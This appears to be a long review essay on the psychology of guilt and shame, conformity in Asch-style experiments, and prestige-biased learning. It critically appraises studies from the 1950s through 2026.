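The psychologist Roger Giner-Sorolla argues that guilt and shame are internal models of how others see us. Shame models a hierarchy of social value, as in Gilbert's rank theory, and guilt models a relationship in which people owe each other things. On this view guilt is as social as shame but does not involve rank. A person could therefore feel guilty because they need other people's good opinion, without needing to stand above anyone.

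### Misdeeds that become public

In 2002, Smith and colleagues published the best-known experiment on exposure. Participants read about misdeeds that stayed private or drew implicit or explicit disapproval from other people. The researchers also varied how strongly the wrongdoer believed the act was wrong. Exposure increased shame more than it increased guilt, which supported the view that shame is the more public emotion.

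Two decades later, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Public Exposure and Moral Beliefs*, repeated the experiment online with 1,272 people and did not get this result. Exposure increased both emotions about equally, accounting for 14% of the variation in shame and 13% of the variation in guilt that other factors in the design left unexplained. The researchers had calculated that a sample this size had a 95% chance of detecting a difference between the emotions that accounted for only about 1% of this variation. Uriel Haran, in a review that Chambers (2023) published with *The effect of public exposure and moral beliefs*, called this comparison the key analysis and wrote that the many other results that did replicate were not material to it.

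Participants in the original study sat in a room with about 30 people, whereas those in the replication answered alone on their own devices. In *Reply to decision letter #180*, the replicators suggest that solitude could make exposure harder to imagine, and that a crowded room could have made even the private misdeeds feel public. They also had to write one set of stories themselves, because the original paper did not include it. None of these differences obviously explains why exposure would affect guilt as much as shame.

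Moral belief mattered far more than exposure for both emotions, accounting for 33% of the remaining variation in shame and 36% in guilt. So people expected to feel ashamed of acts that the wrongdoer thought wrong, even when nobody disapproved. A supporter of social-valuation theory could reply that acts people believe to be wrong are usually the ones that would harm them most if others found out.

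The experiment removes the main experimental evidence that an audience affects shame but not guilt. It doesn't show that the two are the same emotion. Exposure might have made the misdeeds seem more serious, which would increase both. People may also use the words loosely, since ratings of each emotion correlated moderately to highly with the reactions that the researchers had classed as typical of the other.

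### Repair, hiding and compensation

Guilt and shame may be easier to tell apart by what people do afterwards. Studies since the 1960s have found that people who have done wrong want to repair the harm. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* describes one in which Regan, Williams and Sparling led people to believe that they had damaged an experimenter's camera. *Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web*, a study of what people reveal about themselves online, summarises earlier research in which people were more generous in social dilemmas after recalling something that made them feel guilty, or after making an unfair offer in an earlier round. Inducing fear did not have this effect, so guilt does more than put people in a bad mood.

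*A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* argues that guilty people focus on their victim, often helping by giving less to bystanders instead of giving up more themselves. Someone who would otherwise divide 30 tokens equally among himself, his victim and a stranger might keep 10, give the victim 14 and give the stranger 6. In this account, ashamed people focus on whoever knows about their misdeed. They tend to follow norms when those people are watching, and otherwise to hide or leave. They may also slump and try to appease others.

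Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied guilt and shame in the same experiment, reported in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*. They told each of 42 people in a brain scanner that they and three others were estimating numbers of dots, and that if any of the four got it wrong, another person would receive an electric shock. The participant then chose how many tokens to give that person in compensation. The researchers had fixed every outcome, and nobody received a shock. They varied harm, through the strength of the supposed shock, and responsibility, through the number of other people who had supposedly made the same mistake. A participant who was the only one to err had the most responsibility. Afterwards, participants rated how guilty and ashamed each outcome had made them feel. The table gives the regression coefficients.

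| Effect measured | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Of harm on the emotion | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Of responsibility on the emotion | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Of the emotion on compensation | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Harm mattered more for guilt, responsibility mattered more for shame, and guilt was more closely linked to paying compensation. The model that best fitted the payments divided the harm by the number of people who had caused it, multiplied the result by a personal sensitivity, and added a fixed amount. With a sensitivity of 2 and a fixed amount of 1, a person who alone caused a shock of strength 4 would pay 9 tokens, and each of four people who caused it together would pay 3. The best model also left out self-interest, probably because compensation never cost people more than 5 yuan.

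Zhu and colleagues take the result for responsibility as evidence that shame protects people's reputations, but it also fits a rank theory of shame. A participant with sole responsibility was the only one of four to fail a test of skill on which they could easily be compared, while one who shared responsibility with everybody had done no worse than the rest. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary responsibility without changing relative performance, for instance by using a lottery to decide whose answer counted. The link between guilt and compensation is also less certain than it looks, because participants rated their emotions after they had paid, and those who paid generously may have inferred that they had felt guilty.

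### Keeping a promise to avoid disappointing someone

Economists use the term guilt aversion for the dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expect. Suppose Anna can send Ben €10, which the experimenters will triple to €30. Ben promises to return €15, Anna sends the money, and he believes that she now expects €15. If he returns *x* euros, up to €15, his satisfaction is

30 − *x* − *g* × (15 − *x*),

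where *g* is the amount, in euros, that each euro of her disappointment costs him. If *g* is 0.5, he gets 15 by keeping the promise and 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 by breaking it, so he breaks it. If *g* is 1.4, breaking it is worth only 30 − 21 = 9, so he keeps it. Had he promised nothing and thought that she expected €5, the same Ben would return €5. The promise works by raising her expectations.

This calculation doesn't depend on what Anna thinks of Ben, so a player like him could keep his word without caring about his standing. But he might also keep it because he thinks promises are binding, or because he doesn't want her to blame him. If he learned that she never believed the promise, guilt aversion would lead him to keep the money, while a sense of obligation would still lead him to return €15. To test for fear of blame, experimenters could have a computer sometimes return nothing on Ben's behalf,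 without telling Anna whether he or the computer had decided. As long as she still expected €15, an empty envelope would disappoint her just as much, but she couldn't be sure it was his fault.

An experiment with a similar game suggests that guilt is not just sensitivity to another person's loss. Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image*, found that people prone to guilt gave more in the basic version, even after he controlled for players' expectations and their preferences about how to divide money. When he gave players an excuse for being selfish, guilt-proneness no longer explained how much they gave, though the excuse did not reduce the other player's loss. Shame-proneness was related to giving when a third person learned of the choice and could identify the giver.

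### Strangers who will never find out

In a much larger study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025), 7,978 people in 20 countries played dictator games. They chose between a selfish and a generous division of real money with a stranger who could do nothing for them. Some saw how each choice would affect the stranger. Others could find out for free or choose not to. A third group saw the consequences and knew that the researchers would publish their choices online for all participants to see.

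People who had the information chose the generous division more often than those who could avoid learning it. Publishing the choices had a negligible effect, even among people prone to shame. The pattern was similar across countries, whether or not they emphasized guilt more than shame.

This is good evidence that norm-following can survive anonymity. It is weaker evidence that shame does not motivate generosity, because the audience was anonymous strangers who could not act on what they learned. Molho acknowledges that people who could affect someone's future reputation might have a much stronger effect. The result also does not show a simple concern for the stranger, since anyone who had that would have looked. Many people seem to have preferred not to know, perhaps so that they could be selfish and still think well of themselves. That motive is a concern for one's own image, even though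 it needs no audience.

Information made the most difference to people who reported more guilt relative to shame on a questionnaire about imaginary offences, which suggests that guilt was part of the reason. But the score is relative, so a person could get a high one by feeling either a lot of guilt or little shame.

Social-valuation theory implies that people should feel less guilty about harming someone who matters less to them. Scrivner and colleagues report ratings from the United States and India in which people expected to feel guiltier about harming someone whose qualities they valued more. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of imagined misdeeds in which liking the victim predicted guilt and fearing the victim predicted shame. These findings suggest that guilt grows with affection or esteem for the victim, but people may still feel somewhat guilty about harming someone they value little.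 The participants in the dot experiment felt guilty about a person they knew only as the receiver of a shock. Neither that person nor the strangers in the 20-country study had any obvious power to raise or lower anyone's standing, although the experimenters could see what everyone did.

In experiments by Mahadevan and colleagues, raising people's status reduced their shame but not their guilt. Together with the anonymous choices, these results make it plausible that people can feel guilt with little concern for rank. They give less support to the stronger claim that people can feel guilt without caring about anyone's opinion, because Zhang's participants expected to feel guiltier when others disapproved.

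### Brain responses to harm and to an audience

If guilt depends less on an audience than shame does, the brain might respond to harmful acts whether or not anyone is watching. In *Caught in the act* (2006), Finger, Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 people as they read short stories, some about moral transgressions and others about breaches of social convention, with or without witnesses. Two frontal regions responded more to moral transgressions than to neutral stories regardless of the audience, but responded more to social breaches only when there were witnesses. This fits the idea, but with 16 people even a simple test would miss an audience effect of half a standard deviation about half the time. The study also compared types of misdeed rather than emotions, and a response to a moral transgression need not be guilt.

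Morey et al. (2012) compared guilt with and without social consequences. When there were consequences, several brain regions, including parts of the medial frontal cortex, were more active, and activity in some regions was more closely related to the intensity of guilt. They suggest that these regions intensify guilt when harming others could have greater social consequences. On that reading, people can feel guilty without such consequences, but the prospect of them makes the guilt stronger.

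Direct comparisons of guilt and shame have found few differences. *The Neural Signatures of Shame, Embarrassment, and Guilt*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, found that both activated the left anterior insula, a region involved in many unpleasant feelings. Shame and embarrassment, analyzed together, activated parts of the anterior cingulate cortex more than guilt did, but no region responded more to guilt. *Using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Brain Activation*, a study of 40 students, found no significant difference, although its method detects activity only near the surface of the brain.

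Zhu and colleagues found that the striatum and posterior insula responded to harm divided by the number of wrongdoers, and that no region responded to harm alone. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, was more closely related to compensation driven by shame than by guilt, but the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). They suggest that ashamed people behave more strategically, since they can choose between making amends, hiding and lashing out, but a comparison between two correlations among 42 people is weak evidence for this. Imaging also can't show that a region is necessary for guilt, whereas patients who lose guilt after frontal damage can provide evidence of that.

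### Guilt and shame in other languages

Most of these studies ask people to rate "guilt" and "shame", but languages may distinguish the two feelings differently, as the doubts about Spanish and Malayalam translations of "shame" suggest. The German word *Schuld* means both guilt and debt, which fits Giner-Sorolla's idea that guilt is about what people owe each other. *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment*, which draws on Chinese and Japanese expressions, still concludes that the three emotions have different attributes. It relates them to "face", which includes both the self a person presents and the self others perceive.

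English-language questionnaires also build in assumptions about how guilt differs from shame. According to the replicators' letter, one widely used scale measures guilt by how people judge their behaviour after private misdeeds, and shame by how they judge themselves after public ones. Someone who feels terrible about himself after a secret theft fits neither description. *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness* found that the shame scales from five questionnaires formed one factor and the guilt scales another, although the questionnaires were based on different theories. This is some reassurance that the questionnaires are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show that the distinction is consistent across languages.

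These problems affect some experiments more than others. The main result of the 20-country study, a difference in how people divided money, doesn't depend on how "guilt" was translated. The study's explanation of that difference does depend on the translation, because the researchers used a questionnaire to identify the people more prone to guilt than to shame.

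## Conformity experiments and the motives behind going along

Guilt usually concerns harm to someone, but people also follow many norms they could break without harming anyone. They wear black to a funeral or lower their voices in a library largely because everyone else does. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by letting people hear others answer an easy question wrongly, then asking them the same question. People may go along because they think the others know better, or because they don't want to be seen disagreeing. Only the second motive is social, so only conformity of that kind could depend on a wish for status.

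### Other people's answers as evidence

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these two reasons their usual names. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads them to do what others expect, where meeting the expectation brings good feeling and failing to meet it brings alienation. They point out that a measuring instrument can also have informational influence. A man who judges one line to be longer than another may change his mind when a reliable instrument gives a different result, even though he isn't seeking its approval.

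Suppose a woman is 70% sure which of two rivers is longer. Three people who haven't spoken to one another, and who each get such questions right 70% of the time, all name the other river. If she is right, all three must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. If she is wrong, all three are right, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should now be

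(0.7 × 0.027) / (0.7 × 0.027 + 0.3 × 0.343) ≈ 0.16.

Suppose a woman is 70% sure of her answer to a two-choice question, and three people who are each right 70% of the time independently choose the other answer. She should change her answer, just as she would if three equally reliable reference books had contradicted her. How much her confidence should fall depends on how reliable and independent the other people are. If each were right only 60% of the time, she would still be 41% sure of her first answer. If two of them had copied the third, they would count as one person, and she would be 50% sure.

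### Asch's line experiments

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had 123 male students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Each student answered next to last in a group whose other members, usually seven to nine, were secretly working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others all chose the same wrong line, which was between ¾ inch and 1¾ inches too long or too short. The students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these comparisons, whereas 37 students who judged the lines alone were wrong on 0.7%. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group, and 27% did so at least eight times. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) criticizes psychologists for presenting this as a simple story of conformity, although about two-thirds of the answers were independent.

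Under Bayes' rule, that independence is more surprising than the conformity. A student who judged such lines correctly 99% of the time, and thought the others were just as accurate, should have been only 50% sure of his answer after one person disagreed with him and about 1% sure after two. He could reasonably trust his eyes only if he thought the others had a shared reason for being wrong, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions. According to Asch, students tried various explanations for the disagreement and had to give them up.

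In interviews afterwards, some students said they had gone along because they decided the majority must be right. Others had lost interest in accuracy and just wanted not to look different. Some students who thought the majority was right still reported what they saw, so a person's public answer can differ from their private belief whether or not they conform.

In another version, 14 students arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the others spoke aloud. They had the same evidence as the original subjects but made errors only 12.5% of the time, about a third as often. None of them followed the majority in its most extreme errors. This suggests that most of the original conformity depended on having to disagree in public, though Asch thought the sample was too small to establish the difference statistically. All but one of the students also assumed that the experimenter would compare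 their answers with the majority's, so the written answers weren't wholly private.

### Anonymity and a group prize

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students and only three people disagreeing with each student. In the anonymous condition, each student sat behind a partition, pressed a button to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed the other people's choices. Some students first wrote down their own answer on an erasable pad, an unsigned sheet, or a signed sheet that they would hand in. The table shows the average number of times students followed a wrong majority in 24 comparisons.

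| Condition | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written first | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Erasable pad | not run | 3.90 |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing written first, prize for the best groups | not run | 12.47 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, whereas having subjects write their answers removed about two-thirds in Asch's. One reason may be that Asch's late arrivals kept their answers from the group, while Deutsch and Gerard's students thought theirs lit up on everyone's panel. Many of these students also failed to realise that nobody could tell whose answer was whose. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that the remaining errors were partly informational.

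They report that the effect of anonymity was significant (*p* = 0.001), which is hard to believe for a difference of about one error between two groups of 13. By the usual calculation, the standard deviation within each group would have to be less than one error. In Asch's main experiment it was nearly four, even though there were only half as many comparisons.

The group prize had a much larger effect. The experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest errors, and students in this condition followed the majority about twice as often as other anonymous students. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others, which no one did in the condition without a prize. Deutsch and Gerard take this as evidence of normative influence. But every wrong answer counted against the group, so a student who trusted his own eyes and wanted to help should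 have disagreed with the majority. The prize also gave the others a reason to be careful, which made their answers better evidence. Some of the extra errors may therefore have come from trusting teammates, or from confusing loyalty with agreement.

The erasable pad put a different kind of pressure on students. Writing their judgements on it reduced their errors by about a third, even though they knew nobody else would ever see what they wrote. Deutsch and Gerard describe this as a norm that a person holds for himself, so that he approves of himself when he keeps to his own judgement and feels anxiety or guilt when he abandons it. The pad also made it harder for students to misremember their first judgements, so pride in consistency may not be the whole explanation.

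### A recent replication with money at stake

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the results for 202 of them. Each participant sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of the ten comparisons. Participants went along with the wrong answers 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. A meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, which Franzen and Mader cite, found an average of 25% across 44 close replications.

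Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced the error rate to 25%. People who believed the majority would have had no reason to change their answers for money, so at least some of the errors made without payment must have come from people who thought the majority was wrong or strongly suspected it. Those who still went along when paid for correct answers may have believed the majority, or may have minded disagreeing more than losing a franc.

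Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, who offered 90 people a chance to win $20 for accuracy. The prize roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. People who want to be right should rely on their own eyes when they can see clearly and on others when they can't. The samples were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if people conform mainly to avoid standing out when a task is easy and mainly to be right when it is hard.

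Participants also conformed when giving opinions. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference across five political questions was 38 percentage points. Participants gave these answers aloud, so the experiment can't show how many had changed their minds. Some may have had no firm view and treated the others' answers as a guide.

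### Measuring both influences in one task

Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, measured informational and normative influence at the same time. Sixty people watched a series of dots on a screen, estimated where the first had appeared and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate. On half of the trials they could move their own estimate towards the partner's, and on the other half they watched the partner decide whether to move towards theirs. The partners were described as either other participants or computers, but all were simulated. Of the two partners of each kind, one readily moved towards the participant's estimate and the other barely moved.

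People moved further towards their partner when they were less confident, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. This is the informational part of conformity. People also moved further towards a human partner who had just moved towards them, but not towards a computer that had done the same. In a regression, the effect of the partner's previous concession was 0.17 for human partners and 0.01 for computers.

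Participants rated their own performance as worse than that of the stubborn human partner. On informational grounds they should have deferred to him, but they did so less and less as the task went on. They seem to have been responding in kind, giving way to partners who gave way to them and resisting the one who didn't. This could reflect a wish for status, since people may refuse to defer to someone who won't defer to them, but it could also reflect ordinary reciprocity between equals.

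Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds when people change their minds about non-social decisions, varied with confidence for both kinds of partner, but with reciprocity only when the partner was human. The same region may therefore be involved in both influences, even though they depend on different information. *Social learning across adolescence* (2022), a review, says it is unclear whether they share a mechanism, and notes that only informational influence necessarily changes a person's beliefs about the world.

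*Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* models a decision as evidence building up towards one answer or another, and reports that complying with a norm shifts the starting point. It also suggests that conformity in Asch's experiment came mainly from the information in the majority's answers. The written version of the experiment is evidence against this, because most of the conformity disappeared when participants wrote their answers, even though they still had that information. The paper does allow that students may have rushed their answers in front of the others because hesitating looks bad.

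### A felt obligation to be predictable

Theriault and colleagues think that normative influence can come either from concern for reputation or from a "sense of should", an obligation felt without any thought of reward. This sense of obligation would explain why people wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet, though hardly anyone would think less of them for leaving.

Under the proposed mechanism, the brain constantly predicts what will happen and uses energy to process whatever it failed to predict. Suppose Amelia meets Bob for lunch every Friday at noon, but one Friday she doesn't come. Bob had predicted that she would, so he revises his idea of her. The next Friday he may eat earlier, invite somebody else or ask her awkward questions, and she can't predict which. If *b* is what Amelia does and *p* is what Bob predicted, the theory holds that her later prediction errors about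 Bob grow in proportion to |*b* − *p*|. By doing what he expects, she keeps him predictable and saves energy.

Theriault and colleagues argue that people learn over time how others react when someone violates their expectations, and come to feel uneasy before doing so themselves. They call this unease the sense of should. In their account, it requires no innate social drive, only memory, general learning ability, the ability to work out what others expect, and a social life in which others react to what one does. People don't always conform, because surprising others can teach them something and because others would take advantage of someone who always gave way.

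The evidence mostly concerns the separate steps in the argument. The brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest, much of it for signalling between neurons. Unpredicted events are associated with physical arousal, such as changes in the pupils, skin and heart. In one experiment, rats warned before each electric shock developed ulcers half as large and half as numerous as those of unwarned rats, even though neither group could avoid the shocks. Unpredictability can therefore itself be harmful. None of this shows that people conform to reduce unpredictability, and any energy saved by doing so may be very small. Theriault and colleagues acknowledge that a demanding mental task hardly raises the brain's energy use, but argue that savings are still worthwhile because the brain uses so much energy all the time.

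The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why people follow norms in secret. If Bob never learns what Amelia did, she hasn't violated his prediction and he won't change. People might still feel uneasy out of habit in such cases, but then the energy saving no longer explains their behavior. Theriault and colleagues put acts that come from a person's own values, such as telling a painful truth nobody wants to hear, in a separate category of moral obligation. Returning the wallet anonymously, as the woman did, probably belongs there.

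Pleasant surprises are a good way to distinguish the sense of should, the motive to meet others' expectations, from a wish for approval. A man whose colleagues expect him to be grumpy would please them by being cheerful. If he cares about approval, he would look forward to it, but if he mainly wants to meet expectations, he would feel some reluctance. Many people would probably feel both, which would support the claim that the motives are separate but would not show that energy plays a role in either.

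Asch's explanation has something in common with this theory. The majority in his experiment offered no rewards and made no threats, and he called it a neutral chorus of voices. He thought students were upset because people need to agree on basic facts to act together, and this agreement had suddenly failed.

### Rank or rejection

The usual descriptions of normative conformity do not mention rank. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that a student might go along with acquaintances to avoid being ridiculed or thought badly of, or out of obligation. The 2025 review *Loneliness and social conformity* describes the motive as gaining acceptance or avoiding rejection. Asch's students spoke of loneliness and of fears that they would stand out, reveal a personal defect or meet with the group's disapproval.

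A wish to gain status is a poor explanation for conformity in these experiments, because agreeing with eight people about a line can't put anyone above them. Someone who wanted to stand out would do better to be the only person who got it right. Theriault and colleagues note that non-conformists are often popular. In an experiment that Franzen and Mader cite, men who had been thinking about attracting a partner gave more independent judgements than women in the same condition. A fear of losing status explains conformity better, since a student who gives an apparently absurd answer may lose the others' respect. This fear is still a concern for status, and it is hard to separate from a fear of rejection because the same answer can lead to both disrespect and rejection.

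Some evidence suggests that people conform to be accepted. In *Reminders of behavioral disinhibition increase public conformity in the Asch paradigm*, participants who described a time when they had acted without inhibitions later conformed more in public than those who answered questions about public transport. They also behaved more affiliatively towards members of their own group. Wanting to be closer to the group would explain both results, though remembering uninhibited behavior might also make people wary of looking foolish.

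Asch's data give less support to fear of rejection as a simple explanation for conformity. At one of his three colleges, the students often knew the people contradicting them, some of whom were friends they would have to face afterwards. These students seemed the most distressed but had the lowest error rate, at 33.4%, against 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two. The differences weren't significant, and this college also taught its students to stand up for their convictions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

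If conformity depends on wanting approval, people who want it more should conform more. Franzen and Mader found no clear relationship between conformity and scores on a ten-item questionnaire about the need for approval, apart from a small positive one among women. Self-esteem made no clear difference either. Six comparisons are a rough measure of how readily someone conforms, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The forecasts that Mahadevan and colleagues invented might be a better test. If students conformed less after reading that people would always enjoy their company, but not after reading that people would respect them, fear of rejection would be the more likely motive.

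Researchers could also change the status of the majority, which Asch deliberately kept equal to the student's. He noticed that status might matter when one independent student remarked, with a superior air, that he was the only engineer in the group. But high-status people are often better informed, more useful as friends and more able to punish, so people could conform more to them for several reasons. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant who follows a senior physician, perhaps because of the physician's greater knowledge or power. It describes a method by Schöbel and colleagues that measures how much weight people give to public advice compared with private evidence of known reliability. Any weight beyond what the advice justifies would need another explanation.

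In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025), researchers told some observers that the first person to speak in a meeting was "very popular". They predicted that these observers would more often expect later speakers to vote with him against their own private beliefs. This tests observers' beliefs about how popularity affects speakers, not its actual effect on them.

The most useful comparison would involve strangers who are admired for skills unrelated to judging lines and whom the participants will never meet again. If participants conformed more to these strangers in public but not in private, the difference would be hard to explain by information or fear of punishment. It would not show that participants wanted rank, however. They might care more about the good opinion of people they admire, as Byrnes's Approval Reward predicts, without wanting anyone to look up to them.

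## Copying admired people without wanting to be admired

A fan may care what a musician thinks of her without wanting fans of her own. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's "information goods" theory of prestige, from *The evolution of prestige*, gives a reason to expect people like her. In this theory, learners give others prestige to get the chance to learn from them, and need not want any for themselves.

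### How learning could produce prestige

According to the theory, natural selection would favour people who could judge whom to copy. Where some people catch far more fish than others, a beginner who copies the best fisher will do better than one who copies a neighbour at random. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, add that beginners often can't tell which of an expert's habits matter. A girl who wants to hunt as well as the best hunter in her community sees him leave early, eat a lot of carrots, say a prayer before he shoots and put a third feather on his arrows. Any of these might help, so she copies most of them.

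Copying an expert in detail requires spending time with him, and a good hunter can't have everyone in the village with him at once. Learners therefore compete for his company by offering praise, gifts or help with his work. The anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown saw younger men among the Andaman Islanders attach themselves to skilled and generous hunters, give them presents and help them cut canoes.

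This deference then helps other learners. A newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can see whom everyone else watches and listens to, and start by copying him. Researchers call this prestige bias, and distinguish it from success bias, which is copying whoever gets the best results. Prestige bias works only if the earlier learners chose well.

*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prestigious people are those whom others have already copied many times, which can happen by luck. Suppose two equally good potters have one pupil each, and every new pupil chooses a potter with probability proportional to the number of pupils that potter already has. When there are 100 pupils in total, the first potter is as likely to have 90 of them as 50.

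### The learner's motives and the expert's

A learner needs to notice whom others admire, want to be near that person and be willing to give presents or help in return, but she doesn't need to want admiration herself. The expert has a reason to want admiration, because it brings him presents and help, though he could want only those. So the theory doesn't require anyone to want both to be near admired people and to be admired. It does make it likely that many people want both, since most people are learners when they are young and some become experts later. But the two motives would have evolved for different reasons, and a person could have one strongly and the other weakly.

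Henrich and Gil-White do give the learner a social motive. They think people evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with those they copy, which is a sensitivity to the approval of a few people. It could also involve some concern for rank. If a hunter can take only two companions, each of three admirers has a reason to want the hunter to prefer him to the others. That aim is much narrower than high standing in the village, and an admirer may lose interest in it once he can hunt.

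A learner might also pick up a wish for admiration by copying. If beginners copy many of an expert's habits together, a boy who learns to feather arrows from a hunter who likes praise may come to like praise too. Status-seeking would then result from copying prestigious people rather than cause it.

Even where people punish open status-seeking, they follow experts. In the Kalahari, hunters who have had more than a couple of successes in a row take time off to avoid envy, and the band insults the animals they bring home to keep the hunters from becoming proud. Skilled hunters still lead hunting parties, and their opinions count for a little more. The precautions against envy and pride, like those in Boehm's bands, suggest that some hunters want admiration.

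Copying could also spread norms among people who don't care about status. Henrich and colleagues built a model that leaves out reputation and punishment. People form teams at random, and each can give up an amount *c* to produce a benefit *b* that the whole team shares equally. The leader acts first, and each follower copies the leader with probability *p*. In a large team, the chance that two given followers have both copied the leader is *p*², so people who contribute tend to be in teams with others who do. If *p* is 0.5, this chance is 0.25, and contributing spreads over generations as long as *b* is more than four times *c*.

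The result depends on followers keeping the habit of contributing. If they went along with the leader out of deference and later returned to their old ways, contributing would not spread in large teams. The model shows that a costly norm can spread without any reward for status, provided that people really learn from leaders. It assumes that people tend to copy leaders, so it can't show that they do so without a social motive.

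### Tests with children

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) ran the first direct tests of prestige bias in children. They showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video in which two bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The children then saw each adult separately choose between two foods or drinks, use a new toy or name an object, and faced the same choices themselves. The odds that a child would copy an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. The effect appeared for toys and for food and drink, but not for names.

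In a second study with 48 children, the bystanders watched one woman either use objects or choose food. Children copied her about 69% of the time when the test involved the same activity and 52% when it involved the other, where chance would give 50%. Children this young seem to have treated the bystanders' attention as evidence of a particular skill, not as a sign that the woman was generally worth imitating.

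The children's other answers are more useful for understanding their motives. When asked whom the bystanders had been looking at, only 22 children named one of the women, and only 12 of those were right. The children also didn't prefer the woman the bystanders had watched when choosing a playmate. They followed her without seeming to want her company or being able to say that she was popular. But an experimenter was asking the questions, so a wish to please the experimenter could have affected their choices.

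The review *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes an experiment in which children aged two to seven saw two women use a puzzle box in ways that included pointless steps. The children copied those steps equally from a woman whom others had watched and one whom others had ignored. In another experiment, five-year-olds copied pointless steps more from their head teacher than from adults of lower rank. A head teacher is familiar and has authority over them, so they may have been obeying her.

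### Evidence from villages

In Fiji, people who thought that someone was the best yam grower were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from that person. They were also two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from that person, even after Henrich and colleagues adjusted for how skilled the learners thought the person was in those areas. This fits the idea that people copy experts in areas beyond their expertise, unlike the children in the second study. But success at growing yams isn't the same as prestige, and a good gardener may also know more than average about plants.

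Whether prestige identifies skilled people varies from place to place. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, hunters with better reputations had better aim, could pull stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Tsimane' villagers in Bolivia still respect good hunters, but influence in community meetings now goes to people with schooling and fluent Spanish. A boy there who copied the most respected hunter might learn a skill his village needs less and less.

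Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that the evidence for prestige bias, a preference for copying people with prestige, is mixed and that there are few studies. They also cite a survey of ethnographic records that found little sign of this preference, although earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

### An online quiz where prestige emerged

In most experiments, researchers tell participants who is prestigious. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop among the participants. They recruited 269 people online in groups of about ten for a quiz of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Players could answer a question themselves or use another player's answer, and anyone who scored over 85% won $20. For the first 40 questions, some groups saw the players' scores when choosing whom to copy, and others saw only random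 identity numbers. For the other 60, players who wanted to copy had to choose between two kinds of information, one of which was how often each player had been copied during the first 40.

| Groups | First-round information | Second-round choice | Questions copied, second round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Identity numbers | Identity numbers or times copied | 9% | 66.9% |
| Prestige | Scores | Identity numbers or times copied | 13.5% | 69.7% |
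| Success | Scores | Scores or times copied | 15% | 69.5% |

In the prestige groups, players clearly preferred to see how often others had been copied, which was a reliable sign of skill because it depended on scores. In the success groups, they preferred to see the scores. Players in the control groups, where the number of times copied was uninformative, showed no clear preference. The theory predicts this pattern if people use prestige as a substitute for information they can't get.

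In the control groups, the estimated chance of choosing the copying record over the identity numbers was about 83%, but the range ran from about 45% to 97%. The experiment was too small to rule out that people are drawn to popularity even when it is worthless. The differences in average score were also too small to be reliable, and about two-thirds of the players copied on fewer than ten questions.

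The quiz is useful for studying motives mainly because the players had hardly anyone to impress. They were strangers identified by numbers, and they copied to get answers right. They could have wanted a high score out of pride or to win the prize, but they had little reason to hope that the person they copied would think well of them.

*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* reports a newer experiment in which prestige was a reliable sign of skill except when players had very little direct information about one another's results. In that condition the link was much weaker, and several players with little skill gained a good deal of prestige.

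### Better guides than prestige

When Brand and colleagues gave quizzes to established groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, members chose the person with the highest score to answer a bonus round for them, rather than the member they most respected. They could respect someone without assuming that he knew the quiz topics. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) examined whether prestige in one field carries over to another. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, people prefer to learn from those who gained their prestige in the relevant field.

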